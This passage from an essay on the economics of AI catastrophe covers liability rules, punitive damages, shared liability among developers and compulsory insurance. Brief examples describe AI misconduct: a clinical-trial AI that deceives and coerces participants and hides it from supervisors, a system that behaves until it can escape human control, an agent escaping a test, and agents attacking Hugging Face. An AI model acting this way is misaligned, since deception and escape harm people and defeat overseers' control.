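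The ordinary value of a life can still be used for very small changes in the risk. A one-in-a-million reduction in the chance that everyone dies would save an average of 340 lives among about 340 million Americans, worth $4.8 billion. That figure is a minimum for anyone who also cares about foreigners or future generations.

### How much society should spend

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, used the ordinary value of a life to estimate how much society should spend on reducing AI's existential risk. He started from Covid-19, which killed about 0.3% of the people it threatened. Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's output in response, mostly by cutting back economic activity. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large.

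In his model, people choose how much of their income to spend on reducing a risk that arrives once, at the end of a period. The chance of extinction after spending *x* per person is

*δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx)*,

where *δ₀* is the chance with no spending, *φ* is the share of it that spending could ever remove, *N* is the number of people and *α* measures how well the spending works. His main case assumes the following:

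- The risk is 1% over ten years, and spending can remove at most half of it.
- Spending a full year's output would remove half of that removable part.
- A life is worth $10 million, and future generations count for nothing.

The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of output every year for ten years, which cuts the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The table shows what happens when Jones changes one assumption at a time.

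| Assumption changed | Best yearly spending, share of output |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's output removes a fifth of the removable part | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% |
| Some weight on future generations | 29.5% |

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly drawn assumptions, including a risk between zero and 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of output. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs, but zero in a third of them, because the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it. If the risk is 0.1% and the other main assumptions hold, optimal spending is zero.

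One per cent of American output is about $290 billion a year, roughly 400 times what Anthropic may be spending on compute for safety. The two aren't directly comparable, since Jones's figure covers spending by all of society, including governments. His results depend most on what fraction of the risk a given sum would remove, which is also the assumption with the least evidence behind it. Nobody knows that fraction, and spending enough to double the number of safety researchers might not double what they discover. Jones himself says he cannot give the exact right number (Gilson, 2026). His results are better evidence that large spending could be justified than that any particular percentage is right.

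### The owners' own survival

A developer's owners would die in an extinction along with everyone else, so they have a reason to be careful even if no court could hold them liable. But they would bear only a tiny share of the loss. Suppose 10,000 owners and senior employees each value their own life at $100 million. A precaution that cut the chance of extinction by one in 10,000 would be worth $10,000 to each of them and $100 million to the whole group. It would be worth about $483 billion to Americans as a whole. If the precaution cost $1 billion, self-interest alone would not lead the group to pay for it.

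Owners may also hope for an enormous gain. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much extinction risk people should accept in return for faster growth. Suppose AI raises growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, it is best to use AI for 40 years, by which time consumption has risen 55-fold and there is a one-in-three chance that everyone has died. If extra money loses value faster than that (a risk aversion of 2), it is best to stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, it is best not to start using AI under either assumption.

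The same formulas give very different answers for rich owners. With a risk aversion of 2, someone who consumes 100 times as much as the average American should accept at most a 0.07% chance of death in exchange for a chance to double their consumption, because they already have nearly everything that money can add to their life. Under the more generous assumption, they should accept up to 6%. Very rich founders who care only about consumption may therefore be quite cautious, more so than their poorer customers.

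But a founder might also be tempted by a longer life, fame or power. Jones finds that people should accept much larger risks if AI lengthens their lives, because extra years don't lose their value as quickly as extra money does. A founder who hoped to double the years they had left, and valued each year equally, would accept any risk of death up to 50%.

Competition weakens the survival incentive further. An owner who believes a competitor will build an equally dangerous model anyway gains little safety by holding back, and gives up the reward. An owner who thinks extinction is impossible has no reason to spend money to avoid it. The wish to survive probably deters developers from risks they see as large and of their own making, but not from small additions to the world's total risk.

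### Asking how much a precaution would have to achieve

A developer that cannot estimate a risk can still use the break-even method from the earlier comparison of Anthropic's two sets of classifiers. A precaution that costs *B* is worth buying when it cuts the yearly chance of a loss *L* by more than *B/L*.

In the trillion-dollar example, basic safeguards cost $0.5 billion a year, and moving from basic to full safeguards costs another $1.5 billion.

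| | Basic safeguards | Moving from basic to full |
|---|---|---|
| Break-even cut for society | 0.05 points | 0.15 points |
| Break-even cut for a developer with $200 billion | 0.25 points | 0.75 points |
| Cut assumed in the example | 0.5 points | 0.3 points |

The figures are percentage-point reductions in the yearly chance of the harm. They show that a developer with limited assets will pay for a precaution only if it is five times as effective, whatever the true probability is.

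The method needs only a minimum estimate of the loss, so it avoids much of the argument about extreme harms. If full safeguards are worthwhile against a harm of $1 trillion, they are also worthwhile if the harm might be far worse, so nobody has to put a price on extinction. The method is less helpful when a precaution fails the test, because counting the rest of the loss might have changed the result.

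Someone still has to judge whether the break-even cut is plausible, but disagreement about that need not prevent a decision. Suppose a board gives a 30% chance to the view that full safeguards cut the risk by 0.5 points and a 70% chance to the view that they achieve nothing. The average cut is 0.15 points, so the safeguards just break even for society. They would not be worth their cost to a developer with $200 billion, even if the board were certain of the more favourable view, because that developer needs a cut of 0.75 points to break even.

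### Two kinds of sceptic

Some people think the chance of an AI catastrophe is negligible. Under the break-even method, anyone confident that the yearly chance is below 0.15% even with basic safeguards should reject full ones, because a safeguard can't remove more risk than there is. Jones's model also supports spending nothing when the risk is low enough. Bengio and colleagues warn that acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, though they say that waiting for conclusive evidence could leave society exposed.

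The economist Tyler Cowen has challenged people who predict disaster to bet on it. He argues that if they were right, signs of trouble should affect markets before the disaster arrives. Hindustan Times notes that markets do seem to respond to milder dangers, as fear of AI-enabled hacking has helped push up the shares of CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company. But a bet on extinction can never pay out, because neither side would be alive to settle it. Calm markets are therefore weak evidence about extinction, even though they are decent evidence about hacking. A better argument for sceptics is that the experts' estimates don't come from any tested method. That is a reason to give the estimates less weight, but not to treat the risk as zero.

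Other sceptics object that if a loss is large enough, even a tiny probability of it can justify any expense, as in Nordhaus's asteroid example. The objection holds if the loss is infinite but is much weaker if it is finite. Even if extinction is valued at $114 quadrillion, cutting its chance by one in a billion would be worth $114 million a year, far less than the $1.5 billion that full safeguards add to costs.

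The argument regains its force if one also counts the trillions of people who might live in the future. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, accept that this argument demands too much, since it would require people alive now to make extreme sacrifices for small reductions in risk. They think governments should rely on ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which in their view already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes. The break-even figure of 0.15 percentage points is about one chance in 700, which is large enough to take seriously without a theory of tiny probabilities. Tiny probabilities would also be a poor guide to AI policy, because there is some tiny chance that delaying AI would leave humanity without the means to survive a different disaster.

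## Making developers liable for more of the harm

If developers take too little care because they don't pay for all the harm they cause, one remedy is to make them liable for more of it. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) argues that liability should be the main check on frontier AI. He argues that developers know more than any regulator about how to make their models safe, and mainly need a reason to use that knowledge. He proposes changing American law to impose strict liability for the harm frontier models cause and to award extra damages when a small accident reveals a much larger risk.

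### Dynamite, tigers and frontier models

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil wants courts to treat frontier AI as an "abnormally dangerous" activity, like blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. Under negligence law, he expects that a developer that ran all the standard tests would owe nothing if someone jailbroke its model to run a huge scam, probably even if its engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

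Strict liability would bring the law closer to the premise that a developer pays for all the harm it causes. Victims would no longer have to prove carelessness, though they would still have to show which model had harmed them. Weil concedes that accident law cannot cover some harm at all. For example, if one company publishes a model and a competitor responds by rushing out a dangerous one, the victims could not realistically sue the first company.

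The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) is a model bill that any American state could adopt. It declares the development, training and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous. Strict liability would apply to harm on any of these scales:

- 100 deaths or 500 serious injuries, in one event or over a year
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
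- more than $1 billion of property damage in a year

Victims could recover the full amount from any frontier developer whose work contributed to the model's role in the harm, and the developers would then divide the cost among themselves. Businesses that only use the model would owe nothing under the act, and developers could not pass the cost on to them by contract. Tsoy's analysis of fees suggests that developers might charge these businesses more instead.

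The bill also counts a company as a developer if it controls a developer and manages its AI work day to day. Victims could therefore seek compensation from such a parent company even if its subsidiary could not pay, though they could not seek it from a passive investor.

### No change at $200 billion

Strict liability would not change what the developer does in the trillion-dollar example if victims can claim only $200 billion from it. Under negligence, the developer's yearly costs are $1.5 billion with basic safeguards and $2 billion with full ones. Strict liability raises the second figure to $2.4 billion but leaves the first unchanged, because it adds costs only for a developer that meets the legal standard of care, and basic safeguards fall short of that standard. The developer therefore chooses basic safeguards under either rule, and it keeps the model running because the model earns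 $3 billion a year.

This comparison assumes that a careless developer always loses in court. In the earlier variant, the developer expected to lose only 40% of the time and bought no safeguards. Strict liability would help in that case if it raised the chance of losing above 50%, because basic safeguards would then pay for themselves. The developer would still not buy full safeguards, even if it were certain to be held liable.

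As the earlier comparison of the two rules showed, a developer with between $300 billion and $500 billion to lose would take less care under strict liability than under negligence. Weil wants strict liability to make developers shut down models that cost society more than they are worth, but it does so only when the developer has more than $500 billion to lose.

Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways, each with a 1% chance of disaster. A disaster would cause $1 trillion of damage with the first release and $5 trillion with the second, but the second earns more. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the company, so it picks the more profitable release. Under negligence, the safer release gives it a better chance of convincing a jury that it took reasonable care. Ramakrishnan adds that under strict liability, a company's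 own lawyers could no longer urge it to follow best practice as some protection from bankruptcy.

### What a strict rule leaves out

Courts would find it hard to adopt Weil's rule on their own. Under one leading statement of American law, an activity in common use cannot count as abnormally dangerous. Ramakrishnan expects dangerous AI capabilities to spread as more developers become able to build them.

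A legislature could ignore that obstacle, but it would still have to decide which models to cover. A model that can attack a power grid by itself seems abnormally dangerous. It is less clear whether a model that finds flaws in complex software is, or one that finds flaws in simple software. Ramakrishnan thinks lawmakers could draw the line only by weighing risks against reasons for release, which negligence law already does. Under the Future of Life Institute's draft, coverage depends on the size of the developer's training runs and on whether the model could cause catastrophic harm, not on a list of capabilities. If a model had caused such harm, a court could largely infer that it was capable of it.

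Another objection concerns benefits the developer cannot charge for. Suppose people ask a chatbot about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. A developer that must pay whenever someone uses the answer for self-harm will make the chatbot refuse too often. Weil would correct this by subsidising AI work that benefits the public. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not affect this decision, because the developer would receive it whether or not the chatbot answered. Only a subsidy for answering such questions would work, and he doubts any government could run one.

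Limiting strict liability to catastrophes weakens this objection but does not remove it. The model bill adds up deaths over a year across all of a developer's models, so a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could pass 100 deaths without any single disaster. Its developer would have a strong reason to stop it from answering medical questions.

Weil and Ramakrishnan also disagree about how large a gap strict liability would fill. In a 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan discusses, Weil argues that negligence law cannot cover a failure nobody knew how to predict or prevent, because the developer omitted no reasonable precaution. Ramakrishnan answers that the release itself can be careless. A Pennsylvania court held, for example, that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug it knows is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan also found no case in which an AI developer had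 defended itself by claiming that its model's behaviour was unpredictable. Weil's argument is stronger for a model that helps millions of people and might help one of them start a pandemic, because it is much harder to judge whether releasing that model is careless than whether selling a drug nobody should take is.

Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that strict liability could hurt the people it is meant to protect if it raises the cost of insuring them against injury by more than the added safety is worth.

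### Charging for a catastrophe that did not happen

Strict liability does not cover the catastrophes that Weil calls practically non-compensable. He would make developers pay for the risk of these through punitive damages, which courts would add to the compensation for a smaller accident that showed a model to be dangerous.

In his example, a company has an AI system run a clinical trial for a risky drug. The system cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces people and hides this from its supervisors. The drug injures 100 participants, and each is owed $100,000 in compensation, or $10 million in all. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected harm of $2 billion. Each participant would then receive another $20 million.

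In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil gives a general formula for one claimant's extra damages:

*S = N × (C_P/C_T) × (E_P/E_A)*

- *N* is the expected harm from catastrophes for which no court could collect.
- *C_P* is the claimant's ordinary compensation, and *C_T* is all the compensable harm that the developer's conduct was expected to cause.
- *E_P* measures how far precautions against the claimant's kind of injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk. *E_A* is the average of this measure over all compensable injuries.

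The last fraction gives more weight to accidents if preventing them would also make a catastrophe less likely. Suppose half the compensable harm comes from a system that deceives people and half from one that gets drug doses wrong. If halving the harm from deception would also halve the catastrophic risk, the measure for deception is 1. If halving the harm from dosing errors would cut that risk by only 10%, the measure for dosing is 0.2. The average is 0.6, so deception cases would account for about $1.67 billion of a $2 billion total and dosing cases for about $0.33 billion. This would give the developer more reason to work on deception.

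If the scheme worked perfectly, it would fix the problem in the trillion-dollar example. The developer can pay only $200 billion, so the scheme would charge it in advance for the expected value of the other $800 billion, which is $4 billion a year with basic safeguards and $1.6 billion with full ones. Adding these charges to the developer's costs under strict liability gives $5.5 billion and $4 billion, the same as society's costs, so the developer would buy full safeguards.

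### Four hundred times the compensation

The awards would have to be enormous, however. Suppose a model carries $2 billion of expected catastrophic harm and has a 5% chance of causing a smaller accident that does $100 million of damage. Ignoring the weighting, the developer would have to owe $40 billion for the smaller accident, or 400 times the compensation, for its expected payment to reach $2 billion (5% of $40 billion).

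Weil's clinical-trial award does not include this adjustment. The developer pays $2 billion only after the accident has happened, which matches the risk only if the accident was certain. If the chance was 5%, the developer would expect to pay $100 million, a twentieth of the harm it was supposed to account for. Weil describes *C_T* inconsistently, as both the harm the developer should have expected and the harm the system actually did, but only the first gives the developer the right incentive.

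Current law is an obstacle to either version. Courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which victims of AI accidents could seldom prove. Weil told AXRP that the Constitution also limits the ratio of punitive damages to compensation, and that courts have been reluctant to allow high multiples, though some precedents do. In his own example, punitive damages are 200 times compensation. A legislature could abolish the requirement of malice but not a constitutional limit.

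The developer's assets set another limit, since a company with $20 billion cannot pay a $40 billion award. Weil explains that the scheme therefore depends on how many small accidents occur for each catastrophe. If there are 1,000, extra damages can account for a catastrophe 1,000 times as large as the biggest payable award, but if there are ten, they can account for one only ten times as large. The developer with $200 billion would have to be charged in advance for $800 billion of harm, so the scheme would need at least four small accidents per catastrophe.

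Four is not many if agents often misbehave in minor ways first. The Hugging Face breach could count as one of these early warnings. But Weil notes that a more capable system might serve its users faithfully until it had a chance to escape human control. Extra damages would achieve little against such a system.

A jury would also have to estimate *N*. Weil suggests that experts estimate whether the model could take each route to catastrophe, and whether it would. The jury would then judge what the developer should have believed when it released the model. He points out that regulators have to estimate the same risks with less information, because no accident has happened yet. But a regulator's question is easier, because while a jury has to set an amount, a regulator only needs to know that the risk is above the break-even level to require a safeguard.

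Weil told AXRP that juries do not need to be accurate as long as their errors are not biased in one direction. Viscusi's experiments give some reason for doubt, because his mock jurors did worst when probabilities were low and losses were large, as they are in every case of this kind.

### Fewer warnings, the same danger

Extra damages could also lead developers to prevent the accidents that warn of a catastrophe without reducing the risk of the catastrophe itself. Suppose the developer in the simple case could spend $1 billion to prevent the $100 million accident, leaving the chance of a catastrophe unchanged. It would do so, because it would save $2 billion in expected extra damages. Society would gain $5 million worth of safety but lose the warning that the accident would have given.

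Weil's weighting is meant to discourage this, but it only moves damages from one kind of accident to another without changing the total, and he acknowledges that a developer would escape it by eliminating compensable accidents. A developer would also rather pay the victims of a $100 million accident $1 billion to settle quietly than risk a $40 billion judgment.

Ramakrishnan expects any threat of lawsuits to make developers reluctant to look for risks, and strict liability would not remove that reluctance. It could even encourage a developer to publish a model for anyone to download, because if a criminal uses a downloaded copy, victims have no usage logs to show which model was involved. Under a negligence rule, the developer has to weigh that advantage against the chance that a jury will find the release itself careless.

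He suggests that legislatures consider extra damages for a developer that harms someone and had failed to do one of the following:

- look for the harm and disclose it
- hire independent experts to investigate such risks
- use a precaution that a comparable developer already used

After a catastrophe, the company's directors and senior officers could be personally liable for the second and third failures. Their money would cover little of the victims' losses, but they might take a threat to their own savings more seriously than a threat to the company's funds. These penalties would be easier to apply than Weil's, because a court does not need to estimate the chance of a catastrophe to check whether a company hired investigators.

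Ramakrishnan still doubts that such changes would be enough, partly because a company might take further risks between an accident and the judgment. If it expects to be ruined anyway, it has little to lose by taking them in the hope of earning enough to survive. A $40 billion claim would make this more tempting.

### Sending the rest of the bill to competitors

The case for liability depends on the developer being able to pay. Friedman proposes that if a catastrophe costs more than the responsible developer can pay, the other frontier developers should have to pay the rest. He models this on the guaranty associations through which American insurers cover the policies of a failed competitor.

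Suppose the developer in the trillion-dollar example has four rivals, each also with $200 billion. The rivals would owe the remaining $800 billion after the accident. The table gives expected yearly costs under strict liability.

| Safeguards | Developer's own cost | Rivals' expected payments | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2 billion | $8 billion | $10 billion |
| Basic | $1.5 billion | $4 billion | $5.5 billion |
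| Full | $2.4 billion | $1.6 billion | $4 billion |

The developer would still choose basic safeguards if left alone, since full ones would cost it another $0.9 billion a year. But full safeguards would save its rivals $2.4 billion, so the rivals could pay the developer the $0.9 billion and still come out $1.5 billion ahead, which equals society's gain. They could also pressure the developer. Friedman imagines them agreeing on safety practices and outside audits, sharing tools for controlling models, and setting up a joint insurance fund that gives more cover to members with better precautions. Many large American law firms run such funds together, although they compete for clients.

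Sharing liability would also strengthen the incentive to do safety research. A developer that gave a safety tool to its competitors would reduce its own expected payments, so it would recover part of a benefit it now gives away.

Friedman's rule works best alongside stricter liability. If the developer that caused the harm had only a 40% chance of being held liable, it would buy no safeguards on its own. Its rivals would gain from paying for basic safeguards, but full ones would cost the developer another $1.26 billion and save the rivals only $0.96 billion. Full safeguards become worth buying for the group once the chance of liability passes 50%. Strict liability alone never led this developer to buy full safeguards, but it could when combined with Friedman's rule.

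### Who would pay for the pressure

The rivals may not act on their shared interest. Each would save $0.6 billion a year if the developer adopted full safeguards, so none would pay the $0.9 billion alone. Any two could profitably pay it together, but each would prefer to leave it to the others. The developer could also demand up to $2.4 billion for safeguards that cost it $0.9 billion.

Friedman would make riskier companies pay a larger share when a competitor fails, to give each company a reason to reduce its own risk. He suggests measuring riskiness with a formula based on inputs such as computing power, model size and AI revenue. Those inputs mostly measure how big a company is. A developer that bought full safeguards would score no better, so the formula would also need to measure precautions.

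The rule could make the culprit less careful if rivals began paying too early. If they took over after the first $80 billion, the developer in the example would buy no safeguards. Friedman's simplest solution is to make the culprit spend all its own money first. But he would consider exceptions, for instance if the failing company were close to a breakthrough in safety. In such cases, he suggests treating the rivals' payments as loans that the culprit must repay.

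Competition law is another difficulty. Friedman expects courts to accept agreements that are really about safety, but he would write an exemption into the statute to remove doubt. But under that exemption, five established developers could agree on standards that cost $2 billion a year and call them safety measures, even if the standards mainly kept start-ups out. The developers would also have a legitimate reason to worry about start-ups, because a company with few assets leaves the largest unpaid bill for its competitors to cover.

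Even the whole industry has too little money to cover some catastrophes. Friedman's *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, sixteen times what the five developers have between them. A catastrophe that frightened customers away from AI would also reduce the rivals' value just when they had to pay $800 billion.

### Laws and bills in both directions

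The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive is due to apply from 9 December 2026. Making it easier for people harmed by complex AI systems to prove their claims would, like strict liability, make developers liable for more of the harm they cause, but it would not give developers more money to pay compensation.

American legislatures have begun to change developers' liability. Ramakrishnan reports that most of this activity concerns injuries such as suicides after conversations with chatbots. A second model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) deals with product liability for frontier models, and severe psychological harm is one of the dangers that bring a model within its scope.

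Anthropic took a narrower position in 2024, when California was considering a safety bill. According to Weil, the company told lawmakers that it preferred to have developers held responsible for actual catastrophes rather than have rules enforced beforehand. Under its proposal, a developer would have shared liability if its safety plan fell short of best practice in a way that contributed to the catastrophe. Weil objects that best practice may not be good enough while researchers are still working out how to make AI safe. Liability that applies only after a catastrophe also fails to cover catastrophes that would leave nobody able to sue.

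*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes reducing developers' liability in exchange for precautions. Government would authorise and oversee private bodies, which would certify developers that chose to take part. Certification would protect these developers from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models.

How much this would improve safety depends on how much protection from lawsuits is worth to developers. Suppose the trillion-dollar harm would come from a customer's misuse. Without a certificate, the developer with $200 billion pays $1.5 billion a year for basic safeguards and expected damages. It would accept any certificate that cost less than that, but not one that required full safeguards, which cost $2 billion. Only developers with more than $300 billion to lose would accept a certificate that required full safeguards.

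## Compulsory insurance, capital and public backstops

Larger awards and stricter rules cannot make a developer pay more than it has. Lawmakers could address that limit by requiring developers to buy insurance or hold more capital, or the government could promise to cover whatever loss the developer cannot pay.

### What a premium does

Suppose a start-up with $1 billion sells a model that has a 1% chance each year of doing $20 billion of harm to outsiders. A $100 million precaution would cut that chance to 0.4%, preventing $120 million of expected harm. The table shows the start-up's expected yearly cost with and without insurance for the full $20 billion.

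| | Without the precaution | With the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $10 million | $104 million |
| Flat premium of $200 million | $200 million | $300 million |
| Premium that follows the risk | $200 million | $180 million |

The start-up takes the precaution only if its insurance premium reflects its risk. It then pays every year for the risk of an accident it could otherwise ignore, and taking the precaution lowers that annual premium by $120 million.

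Like the developer in the trillion-dollar example, the start-up would not buy this cover voluntarily, because it would mostly benefit the victims. Trout therefore thinks the law needs to require such firms to buy insurance. This requirement would also force the start-up to close if its model earned less than $180 million a year, but a model like that costs society more than it earns.

The flat premium creates moral hazard. An uninsured developer with $20 billion of its own would buy the precaution because it would save $120 million in expected damages. With full cover at a flat premium, it would save nothing by taking the precaution, so it would stop. Insurers often leave part of each loss with the customer to prevent this, but here the developer would have to bear almost $17 billion of the loss before the precaution paid for itself. An insurer therefore has to find out what the developer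 is doing. It can inspect, adjust the premium, require certain safeguards, or refuse to pay after gross negligence.

### Insurance or capital

The alternative is to make developers hold more of their own money. Shavell compared the two remedies in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance as Solutions to the Judgment-Proof Problem* (2005). A firm with more to lose takes more care even if nobody can observe it, whereas insurance works well only if the insurer can observe the firm's care. But a capital requirement shuts out firms that cannot raise the money, including some whose products are worth more than the harm they risk. A $20 billion requirement would close the start-up in the example even if its model earned $1 billion a year.

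Keeping capital idle is also expensive. If $20 billion could earn 10% a year in the business and only 4% in safe bonds, the requirement would cost a developer $1.2 billion a year. An insurer can hold one reserve against many unrelated risks, so it can offer the same protection for less.

Economists have not settled whether capital requirements or compulsory insurance is the better remedy. Trout reads Shavell's work as favouring capital requirements when a firm mainly controls the chance of an accident, and a 2019 paper by Kim and Koh as favouring insurance when the firm mainly controls the accident's size. Evans and Gilpatric prefer capital requirements for firms in financial trouble. Trout objects that forcing a firm to close when its assets fall below a threshold brings it nearer to failure, and fear of failure is what tempts such firms to neglect safety.

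### Texas oil wells

Texas has tried something close to compulsory insurance for oil producers. Producers are supposed to plug their wells when they stop pumping, but a small producer could take the oil, go bankrupt and leave the state to clean up. In the early 2000s the state began requiring producers to post bonds, typically of $25,000 to $250,000 depending on how many wells they ran. If a producer failed to plug a well, the bond paid for the work.

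In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019), Judson Boomhower used state records to study the mandate's effects. It substantially improved small firms' environmental records and reduced their production. Larger firms with better records took over most of the production that small firms gave up, while some wells that cost society more than they were worth stopped producing.

This is good evidence that mandates can work, but Texas was an easy case. There are many wells and producers often abandon them, so a bond issuer can learn which customers are risky. The sums were also small enough for ordinary financial companies to cover.

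### One insurer for the whole industry

To judge an insurance scheme, Trout first asks what makes firms careless without insurance, because an insurer cannot improve incentives that already work. He then asks whether insurers would prevent more harm than their cover encourages. He expects insurance to help little with accidents that harm customers and most with catastrophes that harm outsiders, a category in which he includes any rare accident costing more than $100 million.

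He thinks insurers could correct other problems besides limited assets. Managers often hold a post for only a few years, so a very rare accident will probably happen under a successor, but a higher premium appears in this year's accounts. People also tend to treat very small probabilities as zero. Insurers specialize in estimating them, and the insurers that survive have learned to charge more when a risk is uncertain.

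An insurer that covers several competitors also has a reason to fund research that none of them would fund alone. In the earlier example, a $100 million project would have spared five developers $40 million of expected losses each. An insurer covering all those losses would save $200 million in expected claims, so it would pay for the project. A post published by LawAI compares this to fire insurance. A fire-resistant house also protects the houses next door, and a company that insures the whole neighbourhood gains from all of that protection.

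Some historical evidence suggests that insurance can improve safety. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist describe how Benjamin Franklin's fire insurance company, founded in Philadelphia in 1752, encouraged people to build in brick. American insurers later paid for a laboratory that tested electrical goods, and in 1959 they set up an institute that rated cars for crashworthiness and lobbied for airbags. But fires and car crashes were common enough for insurers to learn which precautions worked.

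Like Trout, Dattani and Kvist have a stake in the idea. They founded the company he works for, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which develops standards, audits and risk models for insuring AI. Trout says the company did not fund his longer article.

Trout doubts that a suitable insurer will appear unless the law creates demand for one. He suggests requiring a few leading developers to insure against catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude, but not against routine losses. They would be encouraged to form a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its policyholders. Without competitors, it would not have to cut prices or skip inspections to keep customers. Its members would also have a reason to watch one another, because they would share the cost of an accident. They already share some reputational risk. Anthropic warned investors that a serious incident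 involving any frontier AI could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

The law would not let a developer satisfy the mandate with a pure captive, an insurer owned by the one company it covers. If the developer with $200 billion put $20 billion into a captive, it would still have only $200 billion at stake, and no outsider would have examined its safeguards. *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* reported that OpenAI had discussed setting up a captive, though the company said it did not have one.

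A single insurer would have great power over who could enter the market. If the established developers owned it, they could use the mandate to keep out a new competitor by charging it too much or refusing to cover it. Regulators would have to supervise the insurer's prices and its decisions about whom to cover, as well as its finances.

### The warning from cyber insurance

Critics of regulation by insurance point to cybersecurity. Insurers who covered hacking in the 2010s had little history to guide their prices and suffered massive losses, according to Semafor. They adapted by raising premiums, narrowing their cover and using better data. These changes protected the insurers, but higher premiums and narrower cover do not by themselves make customers' computers harder to hack.

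Abraham and Schwarcz collected disappointing cases from several kinds of insurance in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022). In Trout's summary of the critics' examples, some insurers underpriced risks to win customers, some failed to coordinate with one another, and others encouraged customers to avoid liability by ticking boxes or hiding information. Schwarcz and Wolff applied the lessons of cybersecurity to AI in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025).

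The last of those failures is the most worrying for AI. An insurer wants to pay less in claims, which does not always mean reducing harm. If its lawyers advise a customer not to write down why an AI agent escaped from a test, that may help the customer in court and save the insurer money, but other developers will not learn about the fault. General Motors' reluctance to use words such as "defect" had a similar effect, even without an insurer's encouragement.

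Trout's scheme addresses some of this. A single insurer has no competitor to undercut, and it has a reason to tell its other members about a fault, because it would have to pay again if the same fault occurred at one of them. He also favours strict liability for these accidents, which makes hiding evidence of carelessness less useful.

He also expects financial regulation to make insurers study rare disasters. European rules require an insurer to hold enough capital to survive a year with 99.5% confidence, which means failing no more than about once in 200 years. But in the trillion-dollar example, the yearly chance of the accident with full safeguards is 0.2%, or once in 500 years. Considered on its own, an accident that rare would not require the insurer to hold any capital to cover it, so the insurer could be as unable to pay as the developer.

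Trout expects insurers to set a minimum standard of safety. He does not claim that insurance would produce the ideal amount, because premiums cannot remove the reward for reaching the market first. His expectation is reasonable if insurers can tell good safeguards from bad ones. Cyber insurers had many claims to learn this from, but an insurer of AI catastrophes would start with none.

### The cover on sale in late 2026

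A mandate would also need insurers willing to sell the cover. *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times, reports that the reinsurer Munich Re offers up to $50 million of cover against errors by AI models. Specialist AI insurers estimate that the largest developers are accumulating potential liabilities of tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, thinks these developers would gladly buy billions of dollars of cover, but said that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". He sells AI insurance and so gains from the impression of a shortage, but developers' experience supports his claim. In October 2025, The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had only about $300 million of cover for new AI risks and was considering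 using investors' money for the rest.

Most existing insurance cover for AI risk is accidental. The broker Aon estimates that over 90% of insured AI risk falls under general policies that neither include nor exclude it, according to Hindustan Times. Insurers have begun to exclude it explicitly. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI this year and is considering others for AI agents. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a count of 2,369 such exclusions that insurers had filed for general liability policies in 49 states by the middle of 2026.

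State officials have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from corporate policies, according to a report cited in CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). Insurers don't have to use these exclusions, however. Futurism's *Mind Your P's and C's* (2025) quoted the insurer AIG as having no plans to use the ones it had requested. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has said it will advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer imposes them.

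Specialised AI policies fill some of the gap, but their coverage is also limited. Bloomberg Law notes that some cover only a named model used for its declared purpose, and others exclude any "black-box" system that the customer cannot explain. The first condition could exclude a catastrophe that begins with a model acting outside its declared purpose, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. The second, read strictly, could exclude every frontier model.

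Even a small policy can be useful if the insurer tests the model before selling it. Hindustan Times reports that insurers often run simulations to see how frequently a model makes mistakes, and that developers use the resulting policies to reassure regulators and investors. A $50 million policy shows that an outsider has examined the model and will risk that much on the result. It is much weaker evidence about a $50 billion accident, because the insurer would still lose no more than $50 million.

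David Sacks, a member of the White House's AI task force, has suggested that insurance could strengthen the voluntary accord that six companies signed in September. An insurer might in some cases refuse to cover a company's executives for personal liability if staff had reported a safety problem. Executives would then have more reason to fix problems that reached them, but also a reason to discourage staff from reporting any.

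### What Anthropic told its investors

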